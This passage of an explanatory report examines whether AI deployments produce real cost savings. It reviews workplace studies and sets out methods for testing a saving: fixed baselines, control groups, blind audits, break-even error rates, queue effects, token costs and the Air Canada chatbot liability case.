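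The measured time includes reading and correcting the AI's suggestions, so this gain already accounts for most of the immediate oversight. In the hypothetical office, the same work would take 13 per cent fewer hours, saving about $78,000 a year from a baseline of $600,000. The assistant would pay for itself if it cost less than 78 cents a case, including set-up. The assistant in the study ran on GPT-3, a model from 2020, so a 2026 system might save considerably more.

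Faster work does not necessarily reduce payroll. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, collected in late 2023 and 2024, to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots ought to be useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but the study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and ruled out an average effect larger than 1 per cent.

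Three per cent of a 37-hour Danish working week is a little over an hour. An employer can't easily save one salary by removing an hour from each of 30 people's jobs. The workers may have done more or better work in that hour, which payroll records would not show. On the evidence up to 2024, though, employers could turn very little of the saved time into cash savings.

Two large studies from 2026 cover whole firms, which were not selected by whether they had made layoffs. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and reduce employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

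*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 12,000 European firms, found a clearer benefit. Adopting AI raised labour productivity by an estimated 4 per cent on average, with no sign that firms cut jobs. The gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms. The study's broad definition of AI includes data analysis tools older than chatbots.

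These results can be reconciled, because a 4 per cent improvement is small enough for many executives to miss, especially if it takes the form of extra output. The improvement is also consistent with a Gartner study, covered by Fortune (2026) in May, in which the companies with the highest gains used AI to make workers more productive instead of replacing them. The Gartner result doesn't show that this approach causes higher gains, since well-run companies may be more likely to choose it.

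Finance chiefs expect fairly small cuts too. Of 750 surveyed at US firms for a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, 44 per cent planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026. The plans came to about 502,000 jobs, or 0.4 per cent of jobs across the economy, as Fortune (2026) reported in March. By the end of October, Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted 121,401 announced cuts that employers attributed to AI, about a quarter of the number planned. The rest may have been unannounced cuts, vacancies that employers left unfilled or plans they dropped.

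### How often savings disappear

The surveys allow a rough estimate of how many employers have reversed an AI-related job cut. In Gartner's sample, 20 per cent of employers had cut jobs because of AI, compared with 39 per cent in Orgvue's. Orgvue and Robert Half both found that about a third of such employers later rehired. If these figures held for employers in general, between 6 and 13 per cent would have reversed at least one cut. Using Careerminds' rehiring rate of 68 per cent instead would raise the upper figure to about 27 per cent. These estimates are uncertain because the samples cover different industries and countries.

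The share of employers that lost money is harder to estimate, because some refilled jobs reflect growth and some losses never lead to rehiring. Only the Careerminds survey asked directly whether reversing cuts had cost more than the cuts had saved. Its figure of 31 per cent applies to employers that had recently laid people off because of AI, and is based on HR staff's judgement.

The evidence on time savings is more consistent. Rework and checking usually take up part of the time AI saves, but workers in both the Workday survey and the customer-support study still saved time on average. Payroll savings are much less common than time savings, at least in data up to 2024.

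Most of these studies cover tools from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may have reduced rework, but they may also have encouraged employers to automate harder tasks. The rehiring surveys focus on regret, so they also miss companies that saved money without dismissing anyone, as Klarna did by using fewer outside agents.

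## How to test whether a saving is real

Most of the surveys relied on what managers and workers remembered or guessed. An organisation can measure savings more reliably from its own records, but only if it starts collecting them before it switches on the AI system.

### Fix the baseline before launch

Once staff have changed how they work, nobody can time the old process. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* therefore tells officials to think about evaluation as early as possible when designing a project.

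Many organisations lack the figures needed to test a saving. The UK's National Audit Office found that government departments often do not know what drives the cost of individual activities (Markson, 2025, *NAO*). If a department does not know what it costs to process one application, it cannot work out how much AI has cut that cost.

For each kind of case, the organisation should record staff time, total cost, the share of cases that contain errors and the share that come back. Separate figures are needed because AI is usually given the easy cases, and comparing those with the old average for all cases makes AI look cheaper than it is. The records should also cover a busy period.

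Organisations often reorganise their data and processes when they introduce AI, and the reorganisation can save money by itself. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, proposes that banks compare AI with an up-to-date digital process that uses ordinary software tests. The paper demonstrates the problem on a made-up credit model containing five faults, using scripted responses instead of a real AI agent. A script that only repeated the ordinary tests' findings got credit for three of the five faults, although it found neither of the two that the tests had missed. The demonstration concerns the scoring method and does not measure how well agents perform.

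The choice of baseline could greatly change the calculated saving for the invented office with 100,000 cases, which was $112,000 after costs. If a better web form alone would have cut the cost per case from $6 to $5, the baseline falls by $100,000. With the other costs unchanged, AI saves only $12,000.

### Compare similar work with and without AI

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed. Commonwealth Bank's calls, for example, increased soon after it launched its voice bot. A control group largely solves this problem, because a rise in demand affects both groups.

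*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial at Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024 the company randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, while 345 others worked without it. The researchers had two weeks of records from before the launch. Alibaba also labelled which chats were suitable for AI in both groups, so the researchers could compare similar chats.

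| Chats | Average duration | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for AI (5.8% of chats) | −16.8% | No clear change | −0.41 |
| Not suitable for AI | −1.8% | No clear change | +0.09 |
| All chats | −3.2% | No clear change | No clear change |

A manager who looked only at the chats suitable for AI would have reported a time saving of 17 per cent, about five times the effect on the whole workload. The manager would also have missed the improvement in the other chats, which workers could now give more attention. The AI agent dates from May 2024, so the results are weak evidence about a 2026 system, but the study design would work just as well today.

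An organisation that does not want to deny anyone the new tool can introduce it in stages. The UK government's *Guidance and resources for evaluating policy in government* suggests using a waiting list or phased rollout as the comparison. A company with ten offices could draw lots for the order and switch two over each month. It could then compare costs and errors at the offices using AI with those at the offices still waiting.

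### Count correctly finished cases

The number of closed cases can overstate how much work an organisation has finished. In the Alibaba trial, customers contacted the company again about the same issue within seven days after 43 per cent of chats. If each chat costs $2 and has a 43 per cent chance of leading to another, solving one problem takes about 1.75 chats on average and costs about $3.51.

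The repeat rate was 6 percentage points higher when Alibaba's software called in a worker because the customer had become frustrated with the AI. At a repeat rate of 49 per cent, each solved problem would cost $3.92. The chats handed over because of frustration also took 41 per cent longer than similar ones that people handled from the start, so the real difference is probably larger. A short survey of people who did not return would help identify those who had given up.

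For the invented office, the total cost with AI was $488,000, or $4.88 per case if the $40 allowed for each error covers correcting it, compared with $6 before. The software costs only $0.50 per automated case to run, and a vendor would probably advertise that figure.

### Audit finished work

Escaped errors have passed every normal check, so the organisation has to look for them separately. It should give a random sample of finished cases from both groups to auditors who do not know which ones involved AI. Lijo recommends this blind audit because it measures the difference in errors between the two ways of working. Auditors also miss errors, but if they miss the same share in both groups, the audit will understate the difference but not create a false one.

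A small sample can be falsely reassuring. If auditors check *k* independent cases and find no errors, the highest error rate still consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*). Ahmadi Achachlouei calculates that 12 clean cases still allow an error rate of about 22 per cent, and that showing the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 clean cases. The cases must also differ from each other, because a dozen versions of one form test much the same thing.

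The invented office needs only a fairly small audit because it just has to find out whether its error rate is below 8 per cent. If it checks 300 automated cases and finds 12 errors, the rate is 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 7 per cent. At $3 per check, the audit costs $900. Cases that the system failed to finish or returned unusable output for should stay in the sample and count as failures.

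### Wait for the late costs

Seven days may be long enough to see whether a shopper asks again about a refund, but it is far too short to find errors in a tax assessment or a car part. Suppose a tenth of the office's undiscovered errors come to light each month. The office would have found 27 per cent of the errors in a batch of cases after three months, and 72 per cent after a year. If it followed each batch for only three months, it would put the annual cost of errors at about $30,000 instead of $112,000, and report a net saving of $194,000.

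The office can keep following each month's cases as a separate group and compare the groups at the same age. Until the late errors appear, it can estimate them from older cases and set aside money to fix them, as Ford does for warranty repairs.

The test also has to count errors that surface elsewhere. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) point out in *Queue & AI* that AI will look artificially cheap if its mistakes affect customers, auditors or another department outside the work the organisation measures.

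### Decide in advance what would stop the rollout

A trial can protect a budget only if a bad result would change the plan. Alibaba gave the AI agent to all its workers the day after the August 2024 trial ended. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an earlier four-week trial with 5,940 customer service agents, after which the company did the same. Alibaba may have monitored the results during the trials, but one day left little time for a full analysis and no time for later costs to appear.

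Writing down beforehand how the saving will be judged makes a poor result harder to explain away. The UK Treasury's revised evaluation guide recommends registering the plan in advance, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes ‘significantly revised’ Magenta Book*.

Ahmadi Achachlouei gives a rule for judging whether an AI tool that helps a bank review its models pays for itself. The staff time saved per review, after subtracting time spent checking, correcting and settling disagreements, must be worth more than the tool costs per review. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hours saved must be above this break-even threshold, so an unclear result does not count as success. Suppose the tool has a fixed cost of $100,000 and costs another $100 per review, and staff time costs $150 an hour. If the bank does 20 reviews, the tool has to save more than 34 hours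 on each. The threshold falls to 14 hours with 50 reviews and rises to 67 with ten.

### The break-even error rate

For work with many similar cases, the most useful threshold is the break-even error rate. In the net-saving identity, *E* is the cost of errors. If a share *e* of *n* automated cases goes wrong, at an average cost of *c* each, then *E* = *e* × *n* × *c*. Setting the net saving to zero and solving for *e* gives

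*e*\* = (*B* − *A* − *H* − *V* − *F*) / (*n* × *c*)

For the invented office, the top line is $600,000 − $35,000 − $240,000 − $21,000 − $80,000 = $224,000. The bottom line is 70,000 × $40 = $2.8 million, so the break-even rate is 8 per cent. In other words, the office can afford to lose $3.20 per automated case to errors. The rate falls in proportion as each error becomes more expensive:

| Average cost per error | Break-even error rate | Errors the office can afford in a year |
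|---|---|---|
| $20 | 16% | 11,200 |
| $40 | 8% | 5,600 |
| $80 | 4% | 2,800 |
| $400 | 0.8% | 560 |
| $2,000 | 0.16% | 112 |

A system that is right 96 per cent of the time saves this office money if an error costs $40, but loses it a lot if an error costs $400. A buyer needs to know what an error costs in its own work before it can use a vendor's accuracy figure to judge whether the system will save money.

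The same calculation can show how much an error can cost before the saving disappears. At the office's current error rate of 4 per cent, that figure is $80. Lijo calculates a similar figure, in minutes, for an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task that researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5 per cent of the time. Those with AI and some training took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60 per cent of the time. The 11.5 minutes saved would outweigh the extra wrong answers only if somebody could catch and undo each one in less than about 47 minutes. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may well do this task better, but the calculation works for any model.

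### Rare, large losses

An average cost per error is unreliable when a few errors cost far more than the rest. Suppose one automated case in 100,000 leads to a loss of $200,000, perhaps because the office paid the wrong company. With 70,000 automated cases a year, the expected loss is $140,000, more than the office's whole net saving. But no such loss would occur in about half the years, and an audit of 300 cases would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a case.

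The office therefore has to estimate these losses separately, for instance from its insurer's claims data or the experience of similar organisations. It can also limit the size of the worst mistake by sending every payment above a certain amount to a person, though this slightly increases the number of cases handed on. The office should also ask whether one fault could affect thousands of cases at once, as the legal error in Robodebt did.

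### Air Canada's chatbot

A company may have to honour what its chatbot tells a customer, which adds to the cost of an error. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and Air Canada refused the refund.

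Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot is part of the company's website and the company is responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers do not have to check one part of a website against another, so the link to the correct policy was no defence.

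The airline had to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. If a chatbot saved C$6 per conversation, this payment would use up the savings from about 135 conversations, not counting the time staff spent emailing Moffatt and representing the airline. Other customers may have received the same wrong answer.

A small-claims decision carries little weight as a precedent. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced, so a better-prepared company might have a stronger defence. The airline did not say what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the case is poor evidence of how often a 2026 model would make such a mistake. But the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology, so it would apply equally to a wrong answer from a much better model.

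### How much output staff must check

More checking reduces errors but costs money. If a check costs $3 and an error costs $40, checking a case saves money only when the case has more than a 7.5 per cent chance of being wrong. This assumes that the check always catches the error and that correcting it costs little. The office's average is 4 per cent, so checking every case would cost more than it saved. Checking only the cases above 7.5 per cent would save money, if staff could identify them.

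Suppose the system gives a confidence score with each answer, and the fifth of cases with the lowest scores contains 80 per cent of the errors. Checking those 14,000 cases costs $42,000 and prevents 2,240 errors that would have cost $89,600. The office would still need to audit a random sample of the rest, in case the system gives high scores to wrong answers.

Ahuja tested how well this works in *The Checking Problem*. Four models performed each financial document task three times, which produced 5,093 answers to score. In the first set-up, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite its source, state its confidence and decline to answer if the document gave no support. In the third, it did all this, then reread and corrected its work. Ahuja calculated how much output a reviewer would have to inspect, starting with the least confident answers, to leave errors in no more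 than 1 per cent of the total.

The result depends on whether the reviewer chooses the cut-off before or after learning where the errors are. Someone who already knows can stop just after the last error that matters. A real reviewer has to set the cut-off using earlier cases and hope it works on new ones. Ahuja imitated this by choosing the cut-off on half the cases and testing it on the other half.

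| Set-up | Share to inspect, with hindsight | Share to inspect, realistically | Combinations within the 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.5% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| With sources and confidence | 40% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| With a second pass by the model | 47% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

In Ahuja's plain set-up, without confidence signals, the realistic burden was about 2.7 times the hindsight figure. The answers came in an arbitrary order, but the hindsight calculation could still use a convenient stopping point. With confidence signals, the realistic burden was only about 1.2 times the hindsight figure.

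A mistake of the larger size would turn the hypothetical office's expected saving into a loss. If the office used a plain system and planned to check 37.5 per cent of automated cases, it would budget $78,750 for oversight and expect to save about $54,000. If it then had to check all of them, it would lose up to $77,000, as described earlier.

The confidence signals in Ahuja's test were useful but weak. They scored 0.63 on average at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and only 0.52 on summaries of real company filings. The second pass took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up and did not make the answers detectably more accurate.

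A high confidence score can overstate how likely an answer is to be right. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tested a system that released an answer to a difficult question only if an AI checker's score reached a cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.90, the system released 32 per cent of answers at the first attempt, and more than 13 per cent of those were wrong. Letting it revise rejected answers once raised the share released to 63 per cent and the error rate to 14.4 per cent. When the system required a perfect score and allowed up to ten rounds, the error rate fell to 1.5 per cent. An organisation should therefore use its own audited cases to choose the cut-off.

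### Why average speed misleads

A team can finish the average task faster while its customers wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo show this with a standard formula for a queue with one server, such as a single specialist who handles every difficult case. If tasks arrive at random, the average wait before work begins is

*W* = λE[*S*²] / (2(1 − ρ))

Here λ is the number of arrivals per minute and *S* is the time a task takes. E[*S*²] is the average of the squared times, and ρ is the share of time the specialist is busy, which equals λ times the average task time.

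Suppose five tasks arrive each hour, or one every 12 minutes on average, and each takes exactly 10 minutes. The squared time is always 100 and the specialist is busy 10/12 of the time, so

*W* = (100/12) / (2 × 2/12) = 25 minutes.

Now suppose AI cuts 90 per cent of tasks to 5 minutes, but the other 10 per cent contain errors and take 45. The average falls from 10 minutes to 9. But the average of the squares rises to 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 2,025 = 225, and

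*W* = (225/12) / (2 × 3/12) = 37.5 minutes.

The average wait is 50 per cent longer because everyone who arrives during a 45-minute task has to wait for it to finish. A report on average handling time would show a 10 per cent improvement.

AI can also shorten the queue if the specialist was close to being overwhelmed. At 5.8 arrivals an hour, the wait is 145 minutes without AI, when every task takes 10 minutes, and about 84 minutes with AI, when task times are mixed. In this example, the waits are equal at roughly 5.6 arrivals an hour. Above six, the specialist could not keep up without AI.

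Bartolucci and Vivo's model is theoretical, and it exaggerates the problem for a large call centre, where one long call leaves many other staff free to answer. But the Alibaba trial found a similar spread in how long chats took. The AI finished 35 per cent of its chats alone, and these were about 65 per cent shorter than similar chats handled by people. Staff took over the rest, which lasted longer than if a person had handled them from the start. They were 10 per cent longer when the worker chose to step in, 19 per cent longer when the problem was beyond the AI, and 41 per cent longer when software flagged a frustrated customer.

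Long queues may also lead to more errors. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a busy reviewer sensibly checks fewer AI drafts and spends less time on each, because every minute of checking delays the tasks still waiting. An audit in a quiet month could therefore underestimate errors in a busy one.

An employer pays for total hours, which can change by a different percentage from the time for a typical task. Lijo reanalysed METR's 2025 trial and found that AI increased the time for a typical task by 19 per cent but total hours by 24 per cent, because task times varied more with AI.

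### Freed time and lower spending

Even a well-measured time saving may not be cashable, meaning that it may not reduce spending. The UK government has said that an AI assistant saved civil servants 26 minutes a day. A committee of the UK Parliament asked how officials had calculated this "curiously specific" figure, and whether the benefits would outweigh the cost of new roles and infrastructure. Verdict, a technology news site, argued that none of the £50 million of value attributed to the trial of Microsoft's Copilot was a cashable saving. The time could still be valuable if civil servants used it to clear a backlog, but it would not free up money to pay for the licences.

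*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model called AAM/5C. Goujon, who works for IBM, imagines a company whose AI agents handle faults in a computer system of 500 components. All the inputs are assumptions, and the model leaves out the cost of building the system.

Without the agents, the company would spend about €5 million a year on staff time to handle 36,500 alerts and incidents. In the central scenario, the agents avoid €1.69 million of that work. Goujon deducts 20 per cent for supervising them and another 6 per cent for their errors, which leaves €1.25 million. Running the agents costs €450,000 a year, including two full-time staff to govern them. The net saving as defined here is therefore about €800,000, but only if the company can turn all the freed time into lower spending.

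| Share of the €1.25 million that becomes cash | Cash saved | Cash left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | €250,000 | −€200,000 |
| 36% | €450,000 | about zero |
| 50% | €625,000 | €175,000 |
| 100% | €1,250,000 | €800,000 |

In the optimistic scenario, the agents pay for themselves once 21 per cent of the saving becomes cash, but in the conservative scenario they lose money even if all of it does. These results depend on Goujon's guesses, so they aren't evidence that such a system would save money. They show why a finance department should ask separately what share of the saving will become cash, which budget will shrink and when.

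### What the model costs to use

Many AI suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Goujon assumes an average price of €18 per million tokens. At that price, the tokens cost about €30,000 a year, or 83 cents per incident. That is 7 per cent of the running cost, while the people who govern the agents account for 60 per cent.

Fees for short, well-defined tasks can be tiny. Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers ran 540 sessions on 2026 models for a total of $9.27 at list prices. But having a cheap model draft each brief and a stronger one review it cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long. Neither method left errors in the final briefs, so the review added cost without improving the result. Lijo could tell the review was unnecessary only because an automatic check had already found 140 of the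 cheap model's drafts to be correct.

Agents that read many documents and retry failed steps use far more tokens. Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a limit of $5 and 150,000 tokens for one review of a bank's model, which is little compared with the cost of hours of an expert's time. The invented office, where a case used to cost $6, budgeted a fee of $0.50 per automated case. Its saving disappears if the fee reaches $2.10, so at $5 automation would cost more than the old process.

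A pilot should record the total cost of each correctly finished case, including failed attempts, retries and any second model that checks the work. It should also test the budget against higher prices and longer cases. The cost per case may rise even as token prices fall, because staff give the agents harder work or let them run longer.

### Whether full accounting is worth the trouble

Managers can fairly object that testing takes time and money. If the saving is real, a three-month delay costs the hypothetical office $28,000. The AI model may also be out of date by the time the results arrive.

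Most of this work seems inexpensive for an organisation that already logs its cases. Lijo writes of a similar checklist that "none of it is expensive; most of it is bookkeeping". The office could audit 300 cases in each group for $1,800. If it also paid someone $20,000 to design and analyse the trial, the total would be about a fifth of one year's net saving. A staggered rollout would reduce the delay, because some staff would use the system from the start. The office could then keep a small comparison group and repeat the audit whenever the supplier changes the model, instead of measuring everything again.

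People make mistakes too, so it is unfair to count AI's errors without counting theirs, and including them can change the result. Suppose the office's clerks used to get 3 per cent of the same 70,000 cases wrong, at $40 per error, and the $6 baseline did not include this cost. Avoiding those errors would save another $84,000, raising the net saving from $112,000 to $196,000 and the break-even error rate from 8 to 11 per cent. A blind audit of both groups measures the human error rate at little extra cost, and some organisations will find that AI is more accurate.

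The objection about cost is strongest for rare, serious errors. Showing that fewer than one case in 1,000 goes wrong takes almost 3,000 independent cases without an error, and an expert may have to check each one. An organisation with a few hundred cases a year cannot get that evidence from a pilot. It can keep people checking the cases where an error would be serious, and include the cost of those checks when it calculates the saving.
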